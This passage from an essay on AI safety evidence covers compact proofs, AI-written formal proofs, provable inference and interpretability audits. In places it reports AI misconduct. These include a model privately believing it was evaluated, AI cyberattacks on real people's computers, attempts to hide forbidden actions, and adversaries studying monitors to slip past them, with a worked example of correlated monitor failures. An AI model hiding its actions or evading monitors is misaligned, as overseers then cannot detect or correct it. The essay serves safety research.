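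Another candidate parameter, from work on compact proofs, is unexplained dimensionality. Gross and colleagues define it as the number of values needed to describe the model's behaviour fully once we accept the structure that the proof assumes. It falls from about 2^30 for a proof that runs every input to 2^14 for one that checks combinations of three numbers and about 2^13 for one that checks combinations of two. Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. This relationship was observed in one family of models and is not a tractability theorem. Even the smallest values are in the thousands.

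Compact proofs are already useful for comparing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that proposed contradictory mechanisms for networks trained on the same algorithmic task, though both explanations had seemed valid. If one explanation gives a tighter bound than the other with a proof of the same length, we have a reason to prefer it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues has continued in this direction.

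### Proofs written by AI

Gross and colleagues designed their 102 proof strategies by hand. AI could now do much more of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross, who led the work on compact proofs, are among its authors. The proofs have 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library on average.

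Some of them establish the kind of universal claim a safety argument needs. For example, they show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof or follow each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model's mistakes do not matter here, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. As a result, finding proofs, including very long ones, has become much easier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to turn a proof that originally filled 129 pages into 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

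A better prover cannot reduce the length of the shortest possible proof. If NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, then in any proof system some true universal claims about networks have no proof of reasonable length. In the colouring result above, the solver needed only two days to find a proof, but the proof took up about 200 terabytes.

A long proof can still be practical to check. A computer performing a billion steps a second could check a proof with one step for each of Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion weights in about 46 minutes. If the number of steps grew with the square of the number of weights, checking would take about 245 million years. Practical checking therefore depends on whether trained networks have enough structure for proofs of roughly linear length, and the problem of accumulating errors gives some reason to doubt that they do. AI could help by finding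 structure that people have missed.

Software is also easier to prove things about than a neural network. Programmers divide their code into functions with defined purposes, and "no memory error" has an exact meaning. Claude had a human proof to follow for Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody has a comparable proof that a frontier model never deceives its users, or even a formal definition of deception. The most immediate benefit for AI safety may therefore come from verifying the software around a model. AI-written proofs could show that a sandbox has no memory errors, or that a payment program accepts only accounts on the approved list.

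Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a particular model and then prove cryptographically that each response came from it. This matters because assurance about one model is useless if a routing service secretly substitutes another. The proof shows what the model computed on one prompt, but not why, or what it would do on other prompts.

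### How developers use interpretability

Developers' safety assessments, many of which are published in the system cards that accompany new models, mostly use interpretability for causal claims and to improve rate claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one use in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The method trains the translator from activations to text mentioned earlier, and a second model that reconstructs the activations from the text. In some cases, the translator's text indicated that Claude believed it was being evaluated, even though Claude had not said so.

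The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful or readable descriptions, so a description could be wrong in ways that training doesn't correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore present their findings as case studies and check them with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is good evidence that the tool helps auditors find problems, but it doesn't show how many they still miss.

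*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains how such work has changed Anthropic's plans. The team's main long-term aim was to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

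One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing the reasoning down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another is that incidents need investigation, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people's computers and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which parts of its context influenced it. Claims about either are causal claims about particular events, and an investigator can test them by changing the context or the activations and running the model again.

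Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, as described earlier. Anthropic says publicly only that its methods make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect, which is far from showing that either is absent.

### Guarantees and other evidence

Some researchers think this is not enough for very capable systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that people could control such systems only if the systems provably met human requirements. In their proposal, AI would help turn what a neural network has learned into a program that a computer can verify, and would also write the proof. The program could then replace the network, so nobody would have to prove anything about the original weights. It is hard to extract a program as capable as the network, and researchers have so far done this only for simple tasks.

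The strongest reason to want guarantees is that attackers and capable AI systems may search for the cases that testing missed rather than act at random, and a single success could be enough to cause a disaster. A monitor that catches 99.9% of harmful actions in a test may catch far fewer when an adversary can study it and try repeatedly.

The argument for treating interpretability as one source of evidence among several is that people already use models without such proof, and waiting for guarantees would mean giving up tools that have found real problems. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can combine interpretability with behavioural tests, monitoring of the model's text and limits on what the model may do.

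How much this combination adds depends on whether its parts fail together. Suppose a text monitor and an activation monitor each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both, but if they miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing. Interpretability can add more than another test of the model's outputs because it uses different information. However, a developer would have to measure how often the methods fail together on known cases of bad behaviour, and future failures may not resemble those cases.

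The two views therefore conflict less over routine uses, where measured failure rates and good investigations may be enough, than over systems for which a single failure would be unacceptable. Those systems need a claim that holds in every case, and such a claim is currently far easier to prove about the limits placed on a model than about the model itself.
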